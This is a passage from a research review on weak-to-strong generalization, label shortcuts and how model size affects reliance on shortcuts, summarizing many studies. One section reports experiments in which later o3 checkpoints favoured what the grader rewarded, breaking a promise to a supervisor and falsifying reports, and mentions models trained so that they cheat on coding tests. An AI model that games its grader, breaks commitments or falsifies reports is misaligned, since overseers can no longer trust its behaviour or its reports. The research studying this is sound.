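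Two more methods select or replace labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) train a classifier to identify questions the student can already answer, and use the student's own labels for those. Shi and colleagues found that removing wrong labels can leave too few good questions in the training set, which weakens the student on hard questions. They therefore improve both the labels and the questions, and reach a PGR of 100% on some models.

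None of these methods can be used as is to prevent guideline shortcuts. Human labelers don't provide internal activity that a network could use as input. A trust function could learn from features of the item instead, but it would need examples with true labels. If those examples came from the same guideline, it would learn to trust labels that follow the guideline's rule. Even with true labels, the trust functions became less reliable when the format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

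### Later tests and failures

EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with public models, using a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. The larger model beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where the models did not already score almost perfectly. The effect is therefore not specific to OpenAI's models, but testing a single pair can't show how it changes with model size.

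The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, though the average improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The method also had little effect in the original study when the gap between supervisor and student was about this size. EleutherAI tried several other changes, including having the student relabel its own training data and dropping the labels that looked most suspicious, but none consistently helped.

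All of these supervisors labeled data similar to what they had learned from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) instead trained a supervisor on ordinary photos and had it label photos with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of those kinds, the student ended up less accurate than its supervisor. Something similar could happen when labelers apply a guideline to a kind of answer its author hadn't considered.

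Jeon and colleagues got better results by combining several supervisors and letting the student learn how much to weight each one. The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without seeing any true labels. But their method begins with the items all supervisors agree on, which is reasonable when supervisors make different mistakes but not when they all follow the same guideline.

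In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents to search for better methods. They first spent seven days tuning four known methods on chat preferences, with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. Their best PGR was 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 97%. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the same method achieved 94% in mathematics and 47% in coding without further design changes.

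The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR score based on true labels, which developers with flawed labels cannot do. Progress was also much harder on real training data. One of the agents' methods estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and combines the label with the student's own prediction. It had reached 78% in the original test, but when the team tried it on preference data for Claude Sonnet 4, it gained only 0.5 points, which is within the range of chance. The untrained model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels, although the team suspects that a better way of asking for those preferences might have helped.

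### How small models differ from labelers

The errors in these experiments come from a lack of ability. A small model may misread a long passage or overlook a chess move, and no short rule describes all the cases in which it does. Such mistakes are much harder to copy than the citation rule. Burns and colleagues expected students to improve less on supervisors they could easily imitate, and their tests with artificial errors support this.

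Pretraining widens the difference between human and weak-model supervision, because it teaches a model what people would say but not what a smaller model would get wrong. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, and so may copy human supervisors more readily. The decline in imitation in their experiments might therefore not occur with human labels, and they warn that their results may be too optimistic.

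They also raise the concern that models may have seen many of the benchmark questions, or similar ones, during pretraining. A student could then ignore a wrong label because it remembers the answer. To test this, they used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a model that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate, the student reached 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%, for a PGR of about 42%. Students can improve on their supervisors even without seeing the answers beforehand, at least in this task.

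Reward modeling looks like the most relevant task, but its results need a different reading. The "true" labels were the preferences of ChatGPT's labelers, so they included any shortcuts those labelers used. The weak labels contained the small model's errors as well:

human label = quality + effect of labelers' shortcuts

weak label = human label + small model's error

Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how well the student avoids the small model's errors. The ceiling model is the large model that best predicts the labelers' choices, so if labelers preferred answers with irrelevant citations, a student that learned the same preference would score higher than one that judged only quality.

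The low PGR is therefore weak evidence about whether students can learn the truth despite a shortcut in their labels, but it does show that large models didn't easily recover people's preferences from a small model's imitation of them. Burns and colleagues don't know why this task was so much harder than the language benchmarks. One possible reason is that labelers' preferences depend on details that pretraining doesn't make salient. In support of this, PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points when the team first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and responses, without showing it which response people had preferred. Combining this with stopping training at the best point brought PGR to around 30% to 40%.

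### When people supply the labels

A few newer experiments use human supervisors. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied models that write whole answers instead of choosing labels. Most of the supervisors were small models, but the researchers also recruited people to write and compare answers under time pressure. They expect both kinds of supervisor to make mostly systematic errors.

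Students trained on small models' answers in mathematics, coding and instruction following did better than their supervisors, but they repeated some of their supervisors' errors and stayed well below the ceiling. Developers would normally try to fix this with a second stage of training on comparisons between answers. Ye and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the student on such comparisons without a separate reward model. When the comparisons were also unreliable, DPO brought little or no improvement. Only a strong penalty on changing the student kept it from exploiting mistakes in the comparisons, but that penalty also prevented DPO from correcting errors learned in the first stage.

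The team got better results by using the comparisons to revise the training data. A judge compared each original answer with the student's, and the team kept whichever the judge preferred, then trained the student again from the beginning on the revised data. This method also outperformed DPO when the supervisors were time-pressured humans and the student had 70 billion parameters. It would be less useful against a simplified rule in an annotation guideline if the people comparing answers followed the same guideline, because they would tend to keep answers that fit the rule.

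Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested a task that models do much better than people. The task was to identify which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. Five annotators were right 60% of the time on test items. A pretrained model could reach 80% when given true labels, but scored lower when its prompt contained examples labeled by people. Those labels were 53.8% accurate, which is close to chance, so the model may have scored lower because the labels didn't make the task clear, rather than because it learned a human mistake from them.

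The team's alternative used no human labels. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the pretrained model can easily predict from one another. The idea is that such labels probably reflect a single concept the model already has. Training on them matched the 80% achieved with true labels. On a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, it also clearly outperformed training on crowd workers' labels.

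The second result also measures agreement with people. Wen and colleagues used the majority vote of four labelers as the truth, while each training label came from only one person. The algorithm could therefore have done better just by avoiding individual labelers' random errors. A shortcut that all the labelers shared would have counted as correct in the test.

The same team used the algorithm to build a reward model for an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4, and compared it with a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The assistant whose reward model used no human labels was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and coding. Anthropic's existing reward model for Claude Opus 4 judged both assistants, so the comparison also depends on how that model scores responses.

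Finally, the researchers gave the algorithm a task with an arbitrary rule. Poems that mentioned the sun counted as better, but the instructions asked only which poem was better. The algorithm did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with mentioning the sun. A model that labels its own data would similarly avoid an odd rule that appears only in a guideline, but not a shortcut it had picked up in pretraining.

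## Experiments that plant a known error in the labels

In most weak-to-strong experiments, the errors are whatever mistakes a small model makes. Researchers can instead start from true labels and add the errors themselves, keeping the number of errors constant and changing only their pattern to see how much the pattern matters. Burns and colleagues did this in an appendix to their paper.

### Errors the student can and cannot reproduce

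Their simplest test guaranteed that the student could imitate its supervisor exactly. They took the features that a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family computes for each item in SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor was a linear classifier that used only some of these features. The student used all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor by giving the extra features a weight of zero. The supervisor learned from 10,000 true labels and then labeled another 13,000 items for the student.

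The student barely improved on its supervisor. It also agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right, so it must have copied many of the errors. It didn't copy all of them, probably because it was trained on a limited number of examples with a mild penalty on large weights.

The team then replaced the supervisor's errors with random ones by flipping true labels until the labels were exactly as accurate as before. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels. Both results fit Li and Cai's identity, in which a student inherits only the errors it can represent.

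Real labels usually contain both kinds of error. For a third test, the team added random errors to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been without the added errors. It had filtered out the noise and kept the supervisor's own mistakes. If labelers follow a guideline but sometimes slip, a student like this one would filter out the slips and learn the guideline.

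### Six patterns with the same number of errors

Burns and colleagues next trained full language models on six sets of labels for each dataset. One set came from a weak model. They made the other five by flipping enough true labels to match the weak model's error rate.

| Items with wrong labels | What a student needs to predict the errors |
|---|---|
| Those the weak model got wrong | A sense of what a small model finds difficult |
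| Random items | Nothing would help |
| The longest prompts | The length of the prompt |
| The shortest prompts | The length of the prompt |
| Those the ceiling model was least sure about | A sense of what a strong model finds difficult |
| Those the ceiling model was most confidently right about | A sense of what a strong model finds easy |

Performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between the six sets of labels, although all were equally accurate. Students learned the errors much faster when the longest prompts had the wrong labels than when the labels came from the weak model. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

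A rough calculation shows why length is so easy to learn. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong. If the errors are random, it takes about 717 bits to specify which labels are wrong, and those bits don't help predict errors on new items. If the errors are on the 200 longest prompts, a single length cutoff specifies all of them. Choosing one of 1,000 possible cutoffs takes about 10 bits, and the cutoff also predicts errors on new items.

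Of the six patterns, the two length rules are the most similar to a guideline shortcut. Like a shortcut, they depend on something visible in the input, can be written in one sentence and apply to every item in the same way. A labeler could follow them, unlike a rule based on how difficult an item is for a particular model.

Unlike a shortcut, the length rule reverses the true label on long prompts, so a student has to work out the truth before it can give the wrong answer. No sensible guideline would include such a rule. The citation rule lets a student ignore accuracy altogether, so real shortcuts may be even easier to copy than the length rule, especially for weaker models.

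### Writing the label into the prompt

In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's label to every prompt in the form "I think this is [correct/incorrect]. What do you think?" The student only had to repeat that word to match the supervisor's labels.

Average PGR fell from about 20% on the original tasks to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, average PGR fell from about 80% to 4.6%, although the confidence loss still helped noticeably on several tasks.

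The added sentence only made the labels easy to predict. It gave the student no information about the right answer that the labels didn't already contain, and it removed none of the student's knowledge from pretraining. This suggests that students in the main experiments learned more than their supervisors knew largely because a small model's errors are hard to imitate.

A guideline shortcut probably falls between the natural errors and this extreme. The text contains the feature that determines the label, but the student has to discover which feature it is.

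### Errors that depend on an unusual group

A supervisor can also make patterned errors because its training data were unbalanced. Most photos of cows are taken in pastures and most photos of camels in deserts, so a classifier trained on such photos may misclassify a cow in a desert. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied what a stronger student learns from such a supervisor. They call the photos with unusual backgrounds the minority group. They controlled how common this group was at each stage but, unlike Burns and colleagues, did not hold the accuracy of the labels fixed.

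Their theory covers linear models that can all represent the truth. The supervisor makes mistakes only because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels. The result depends on three shares of minority examples: *a* in the supervisor's training data, *b* in the data it labels for the student, and *c* in the test. In the simplest case, the two models represent backgrounds through unrelated features and the student has unlimited data. Their errors are then proportional to:

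supervisor's error: k + D × (c − a)²

student's error: 1 + D × (b − a)²

Here k is one more than the number of background features the supervisor uses, so it is at least 2. D measures how different the two groups are compared with the variation within each.

The student in this case can't represent the supervisor's individual background-related mistakes, so it learns the supervisor's average answer for each kind of animal across the backgrounds in its own data. That average is most reliable for the mix of backgrounds the supervisor was trained on. If b equals a, the last term disappears and the student always beats the supervisor. The table shows results when a and b differ, for a supervisor trained with 40% minority examples and a balanced test, with k = 2 and D = 20. The supervisor's error is 2.2.

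| Minority share in the student's data | Student's error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 |
| 20% | 1.8 |
| 40% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.2 |

With a share of 10%, the student is worse than its supervisor. More labels wouldn't help, because these figures are already for a student with unlimited labels.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory with five pretrained image models, which form 10 pairs of supervisor and student. They trained only a classifier on top of each model. The four datasets had misleading associations, such as different birds appearing with land or water backgrounds, and cats and dogs with indoor or outdoor scenes. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, a larger share of minority examples in the student's data increased the student's advantage. When the supervisor had learned from lopsided data, the student outperformed it if the student's data were equally lopsided, but this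 advantage shrank as the student's data became more balanced.

This second result suggests that collecting more exceptions may not correct a shortcut, because exceptions labeled by the same flawed source add more wrong labels. The comparison with guidelines is loose, however, since the supervisor in the theory would become perfect with enough true labels, while a guideline's error remains no matter how many items people label.

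The team also proposed a remedy for cases where the shares differ. After ordinary training, they select the examples on which the student is most confident and train it again on those. They also change the loss, which is the penalty for disagreeing with a label. If the student gives the supervisor's label a probability p, the loss is:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

When q is close to 0, this is almost the usual cross-entropy loss, which grows without limit as p approaches 0. Larger values of q cap the loss at 1/q. If the student gives a label a 1% probability, the usual loss is 4.6, but with q = 0.5 it is 1.8. Labels to which the student gives a very low probability therefore have less influence.

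Retraining raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% to 11.7% across the four datasets. Selecting confident examples mattered more overall than changing the loss. Removing the selection lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, and using the usual loss lowered it by 0.5 to 3.5 points.

Part of the benefit came from discarding exceptions. When the supervisor's data were imbalanced and the student's were balanced, the selection removed a disproportionate share of minority examples, which made the student's data more like the supervisor's. If the labels followed a guideline, the selection could remove disputed answers and so weaken the evidence for the rule. But a student that was already confident in the rule would keep the disputed answers and learn from them again. All the tests used images, so they don't show whether the method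 works for language models.

### Language models that follow a rule for one person

A model that answers by a rule may still represent the truth internally. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this by training models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to follow a wrong rule when it mentioned "Bob". Several of Bob's rules resemble guideline shortcuts more closely than the length rule does, because they replace a judgment with a feature visible in the text.

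| Question | Bob's answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Does the premise imply or contradict the hypothesis? | Whether the hypothesis contains a word such as "no" or "nobody" |
| Is this answer to a science question correct? | Whether the answer appears in the accompanying passage |
| Is this review positive? | Whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words |

The negation rule comes from the artifacts that Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI. Other rules concern geography, authors and arithmetic. In arithmetic, for instance, Bob thinks a sum is correct if its first digit is one too high.

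The team trained eight models on each of 12 datasets. The models had between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the correct answers to Alice's questions and applied the probes to Bob's questions, where the models had learned to give wrong answers.

The probes' outputs mostly continued to match the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the rule and the truth, and 75% when trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The underlying score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. On Bob's hard questions, the best method scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions.

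The same method recovered 86% of the gap for the negation rule in the harder test. It recovered only 40% for the rule about the science passage, which is perhaps the closest to the citation rule, but that figure is unreliable because the models didn't behave very differently for Alice and Bob on this dataset.

Mallen and colleagues also found that the probes recovered more of the gap in more capable models. This trend is evidence about what models represent, and it doesn't show that more capable models are less likely to follow Bob's rule in their answers. A model may therefore get better at representing the truth as it gets larger while its answers still follow the rule, and developers who tested only the answers would miss the improvement.

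The results also depended on the training method and the location of the probe. Most of the experiments used LoRA, which changes a model's weights in only a limited way. When the team adjusted all the weights instead, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69% (excluding the largest model). Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's upcoming output.

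These results may be too optimistic for a judge trained on a guideline. The quirky models were trained on correct labels for every prompt that mentioned Alice, which encouraged them to keep track of the truth. The name in each prompt also indicated which standard to apply. A judge trained under a single guideline has no separate set of prompts with reliably correct labels, and no cue for when to apply a different standard.

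### Following the grader's preferences

A capable model could also satisfy a flawed grader by working out what the grader rewards, without copying any particular rule. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

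To separate them, the team changed what a model believes about its grader. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, and trained the model to predict their text. In one set, OpenAI's automatic graders rewarded one style of code while users preferred the opposite style. A second copy of the model learned from documents with the preferences reversed. The difference between the two copies measures which side the model takes:

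grader gap = (use of a style when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (use of it when users prefer it and the grader doesn't)

The styles were harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. In other versions, the grader conflicted with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the three opponents. The gap changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to all the documents. The increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others.

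The team then replaced coding style with a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish the task. According to the documents, the grader rewarded one of the two and OpenAI's leadership wanted the other.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
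|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the grader's preference roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that reward-seeking increased during this run, but it is only one run, and most of the tests were short programming tasks. The method also depends on the models absorbing the documents, which they didn't always recall when writing code. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later versions had absorbed the documents better, but neither this nor several other explanations accounted for the trend. As a further check, they tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. For one style choice, the average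 grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

A student that copies labels learns a rule from examples that follow it, whereas a reward-seeking model learns what its grader rewards. The fictional documents contained no examples of an AI following the grader, only statements about what the grader rewarded, and the model changed its behavior to fit. After learning that its graders now checked facts, a judge that had copied the citation rule would probably keep favoring citations, while a reward-seeking judge would start checking facts too.

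The training signal also differs. A wrong label can teach a student an answer it would never have given, whereas reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the model already shows at least occasionally. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this limit of reinforcement learning in a small simulation. A trait correlated with reward became more common even though the reward didn't depend on it, but a trait that appeared in none of the possible outputs could not spread.

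Reward-seeking is also useful in more situations than any single rule. A preference for citations earns reward only where graders like citations, but working out what the grader wants can help in every task. *Physics of RL* analyzes a simple mathematical model and suggests that more diverse reinforcement learning therefore makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, enough diversity makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very unlikely at first.

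All four versions of o3 came from the same run, so the comparison shows the effect of more training rather than of a larger model. More training did not always make the model less honest. When the documents stated that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version broke its promise less often than the early one. If a judge behaved the same way, its accuracy would depend on whether it believed its graders checked for truth or only for compliance with the guideline.

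## How reliance on known shortcuts changes with model size

To measure how model size affects reliance on a shortcut, researchers need models of several sizes and a shortcut whose failures they can recognize. When they fine-tune models on data in which the shortcut usually works, larger models mostly end up relying on it less. When they put misleading examples in a prompt, larger models often follow them more. Larger models learn more from the examples in both settings, and the results differ mainly because the fine-tuning examples point towards the truth while the prompt examples point away from it.

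### The HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS for natural language inference. It targets the lexical-overlap rule, which is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. The rule is right about the first of these pairs and wrong about the second:

- "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge".
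- "The actor was paid by the judge" does not imply "The actor paid the judge".

HANS has 30,000 pairs generated from templates, including pairs for two narrower versions of the rule. The rule gives the wrong label for half of the pairs. McCoy and colleagues trained four models, including BERT, on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. The models were almost always right where the rule works, but mostly scored below 10% where it fails, although guessing would give 50%. BERT always predicted that a sentence like "The judge called the lawyer" implies "The lawyer called the judge".

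The overlap rule is an annotation artifact. MultiNLI's training data contain 2,158 examples that fit the rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule gives the correct label for 89% of the examples it covers. A model could learn from the counterexamples to abandon the rule, but they make up less than 0.1% of the training data. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model could keep the overlap rule and handle those with a second simple rule.

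### Larger models, trained for longer

In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) trained models of many sizes on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. Each HANS score below is the average accuracy across pairs that fit the rule and pairs that break it, so a model that always follows the rule gets 50%. RoBERTa is a 2019 model similar in design to BERT but with more pretraining.

| Model | Parameters | MultiNLI | HANS |
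|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4 million | 67% | 50% |
| BERT-medium | 42 million | 80% | 52% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 84% | 69% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 87% | 78% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 88% | 78% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90% | 82% |

From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, accuracy on MultiNLI rose by 13 points while reliance on the rule hardly changed. Performance on HANS began to improve only with BERT-base. The number of parameters needed for this improvement varies between models. ALBERT-base, which reuses the same weights in each layer, scored 69% on HANS with only 11 million parameters. RoBERTa-base matched BERT-large with about a third of the parameters, possibly because of its better pretraining.

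The threshold also depends on how a model is trained. With a different training program, BERT-base scored 54% instead of 69%. Bhargava and colleagues found that models needed longer fine-tuning to do well on HANS, even when the extra training barely changed their MultiNLI scores.

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, varied both model size and training length. They tested models on inference, recognizing paraphrases, and judging whether a text answers a question. The overlap rule can also fail in the latter two tasks. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" share all their words but aren't paraphrases. The table shows accuracy only on items where the rule fails, after one pass through the training data and after six. ELECTRA is another model of this generation.

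| Task and model | Base, one pass | Large, one pass | Base, six passes | Large, six passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, BERT | 3.6% | 27.6% | 43.5% | 68.0% |
| Inference, RoBERTa | 9.7% | 81.4% | 76.8% | 92.4% |
| Paraphrases, RoBERTa | 9.3% | 19.0% | 21.9% | 23.9% |
| Paraphrases, ELECTRA | 17.5% | 23.9% | 35.1% | 42.0% |
| Answerable questions, ELECTRA | 53.7% | 71.4% | 54.6% | 72.3% |

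The larger model did better in every comparison, though RoBERTa's gain on paraphrases was slight after six passes. An ordinary test would not have shown most of these differences, since RoBERTa's accuracy on standard inference items rose only from 85.9% to 89.3% between the first column and the last.

BERT-base's score on inference items that break the rule rose from 3.6% to 43.5%, mostly because it answered "entailment" less often. Its score on items that fit the rule fell from 97.3% to 62.0%, so its average over the two kinds rose only from 50.5% to 52.8%, and it got little better at telling them apart. RoBERTa-large did learn the difference, with scores of 99.6% and 92.4%.

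### Reversed labels in a prompt

A model can learn a task from labeled examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels of these examples, so that positive reviews, for instance, were labeled "negative". They used six tasks with two labels each and 32 examples per prompt. They scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that follows the reversed examples scores below 50%.

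Large models did follow them. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% for text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, and to as low as 31% for models in Google's PaLM family. Small models hardly changed their answers. Size was not the only factor, since accuracy fell only to around 50% for the largest GPT-3 model, which has about 175 billion parameters.

A second experiment suggests that many small models couldn't learn from the examples, which would explain their apparent preference for the truth. It replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no ordinary meaning for the examples to contradict. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On one inference task, PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters were close to guessing, while the 540-billion-parameter model did far better.

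### The effect of later training

Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, can make it resist reversed labels. The accuracy of Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, didn't fall clearly below 50% at any size, even when every example had the wrong label. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues infer that this training strengthens a model's reliance on what labels normally mean. But text-davinci-002 followed reversed labels even though it belongs to a family that OpenAI also trained to follow instructions.

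Jerry Wei, Le Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, undid much of this effect by fine-tuning Flan-PaLM on prompts whose labels were arbitrary numbers, words or strings of letters, so the model had to work out the task from the examples. None of these prompts used reversed labels. After this training, the models followed reversed labels more often, by 26.5 percentage points at 8 billion parameters, 33.7 at 62 billion and 34.0 at 540 billion, but still only about half the time on average. The smallest model also lost 6 to 7 points on ordinary tasks with meaningful labels.

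Brief extra training can thus change how a model treats reversed labels as much as a large increase in size can. Newer small models also follow such labels more than the 2023 results suggest. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they can't follow reversed labels. The main evidence was an "override rate" of exactly zero, but this rate would be zero for any model because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible.

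The accuracy figures are more informative. The table compares accuracy, measured against the true labels, for prompts with eight correctly labeled examples and prompts with eight examples whose labels are reversed.

| Model | Sentiment, correct examples | Sentiment, reversed examples | Hate speech, correct examples | Hate speech, reversed examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 84% | 67% | 73% | 36% |
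| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 91% | 82% | 69% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 93% | 63% | 75% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, pretrained only | 92% | 37% | 75% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, instruction-tuned | 93% | 47% | 67% | 54% |

The pretrained Llama model gave the reversed label on 63% of the sentiment items. Its instruction-tuned version did so less often, which matches the results for PaLM. The three Gemma models showed no steady trend with size. On hate speech, even the smallest Gemma model changed many of its answers, but it was also unreliable on this task without examples.

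Results from these prompts may also understate what the models can do. The prompts contained a quarter as many examples as those in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, and they began with an instruction to classify sentiment or detect hate speech, which contradicted the reversed examples. When the number of examples rose from four to eight, the pretrained Llama model's accuracy on sentiment, measured against the original labels, fell from 66% to 37%. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) scored models against the reversed labels instead and found that all of them could learn from such examples, including some with only 1.2 billion to 1.4 billion parameters.

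### Patterns without counterexamples

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models correct examples with a misleading pattern, unlike reversed labels, which openly contradict the truth. They added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to every example in the prompt with one label. They then added the same trigger to test items with a different label. A model could learn either the task or the trigger, and no example in the prompt showed that the trigger was unreliable.

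Tang and colleagues report that larger models lose more accuracy from this. Averaging their results for OPT, a family of models from Meta, over four datasets gives a less clear picture:

| OPT model | Accuracy without triggers | Drop with the word | Drop with the sentence | Accuracy left with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 8.8 | 29.6 | 54.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 | 30.9 | 51.9% |
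| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 | 29.5 | 57.3% |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 | 32.9 | 57.1% |

With the trigger word, only the largest model stands out. With the sentence, accuracy drops by almost the same amount at every size, and the largest model is still more accurate than the smallest. Tang and colleagues also compare two GPT-2 models, but the smaller one was close to guessing from the start on all the datasets they report for it. It had little accuracy to lose, so its small drops on most tests don't show that it ignored the trigger.

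*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found a similar problem in newer models when all eight examples in a prompt had the same label. On test items that belonged to the other class, six models with 0.8 billion to 8 billion parameters scored 12% or less. The largest model's accuracy dropped the most, but mostly because it had been the most accurate with balanced examples (86%, compared with 51% to 70% for the others). When one of the eight examples had the other label, the largest model's accuracy was 42% instead of 0%. In another test, one correct counterexample just before the question raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same example at the start of the prompt had no effect.

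Models also learn unintended patterns during fine-tuning, and recent results show no clear benefit from size. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied Tülu 3, a model family with published training data. The versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters share the same fine-tuning examples, and all three learned accidental patterns, such as giving short answers to questions in Malay. The smallest model followed the patterns most consistently, but the team saw no obvious overall trend with size.

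One of these patterns came from about 250 examples that correctly reject a false premise, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The 8-billion-parameter model learned to reject true premises in questions with the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues retrained models with added questions that had true premises and correct answers, the models rejected true premises less often. Later stages of Tülu 3's training, including reinforcement learning, strengthened some accidental patterns and weakened others but generally didn't remove them.

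The team found similar failures in commercial models from late 2025, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 called the sum incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. An automated search for prompts that cause wrongful contradictions succeeded in 52% of its final attempts on Haiku, 39% on the larger Sonnet and 9% on Opus, the largest of the three. For prompts that cause unnecessary computer code, the success rates were 28% on Haiku, 15% on Sonnet and 32% on Opus. These aren't failure rates for normal use, because the search was looking for failures, and the three models may differ in training data as well as size.

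### Why the results point in opposite directions

Greater size can help a model learn from exceptions, the items where the rule and the truth disagree, but whether this moves the model towards the truth depends on how those items are labelled. MultiNLI contains a few exceptions to the overlap rule, and their labels contradict the rule, so learning from them moves a model towards the truth. In a prompt with reversed labels, every example is an exception and every label is wrong, so a model that learns from them moves away from the truth.

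Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that pretrained models resist shortcuts because they generalize from a small number of counterexamples. When counterexamples were scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch. McCoy and colleagues had already shown that adding examples like those in HANS to the training data made models rely on the rule less.

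Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from a few exceptions because of their pretraining. They compared base and large models on sentences that the models hadn't seen. The large models had 15% to 33% lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, on improbable sentences, but only 4% to 8% lower perplexity on probable ones. A model that predicts rare text better may also learn more from rare training examples, though this comparison doesn't prove it.

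Song, Li and colleagues (2024) give a matching explanation for prompts in their survey, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*. They list several studies in which larger models were more prone to shortcuts, and suggest that this is because larger models are better at learning new links between inputs and labels from examples.

In the Bayesian calculation from the discussion of copying, each exception shifts the odds by about 3.2 bits if there is 10% random error. The 32 reversed examples in a prompt therefore provide about 100 bits of evidence for the reversed labels, and the 128 MultiNLI exceptions without the negation pattern provide about 400 bits against the overlap rule. An ideal learner with a moderate preference for the usual meaning of labels would follow the reversed labels and abandon the overlap rule. Large models come closer to this ideal in both cases.

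A stronger initial preference should take more examples to overcome, and some evidence supports this. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to adopt reversed sentiment labels than to adopt a persona.

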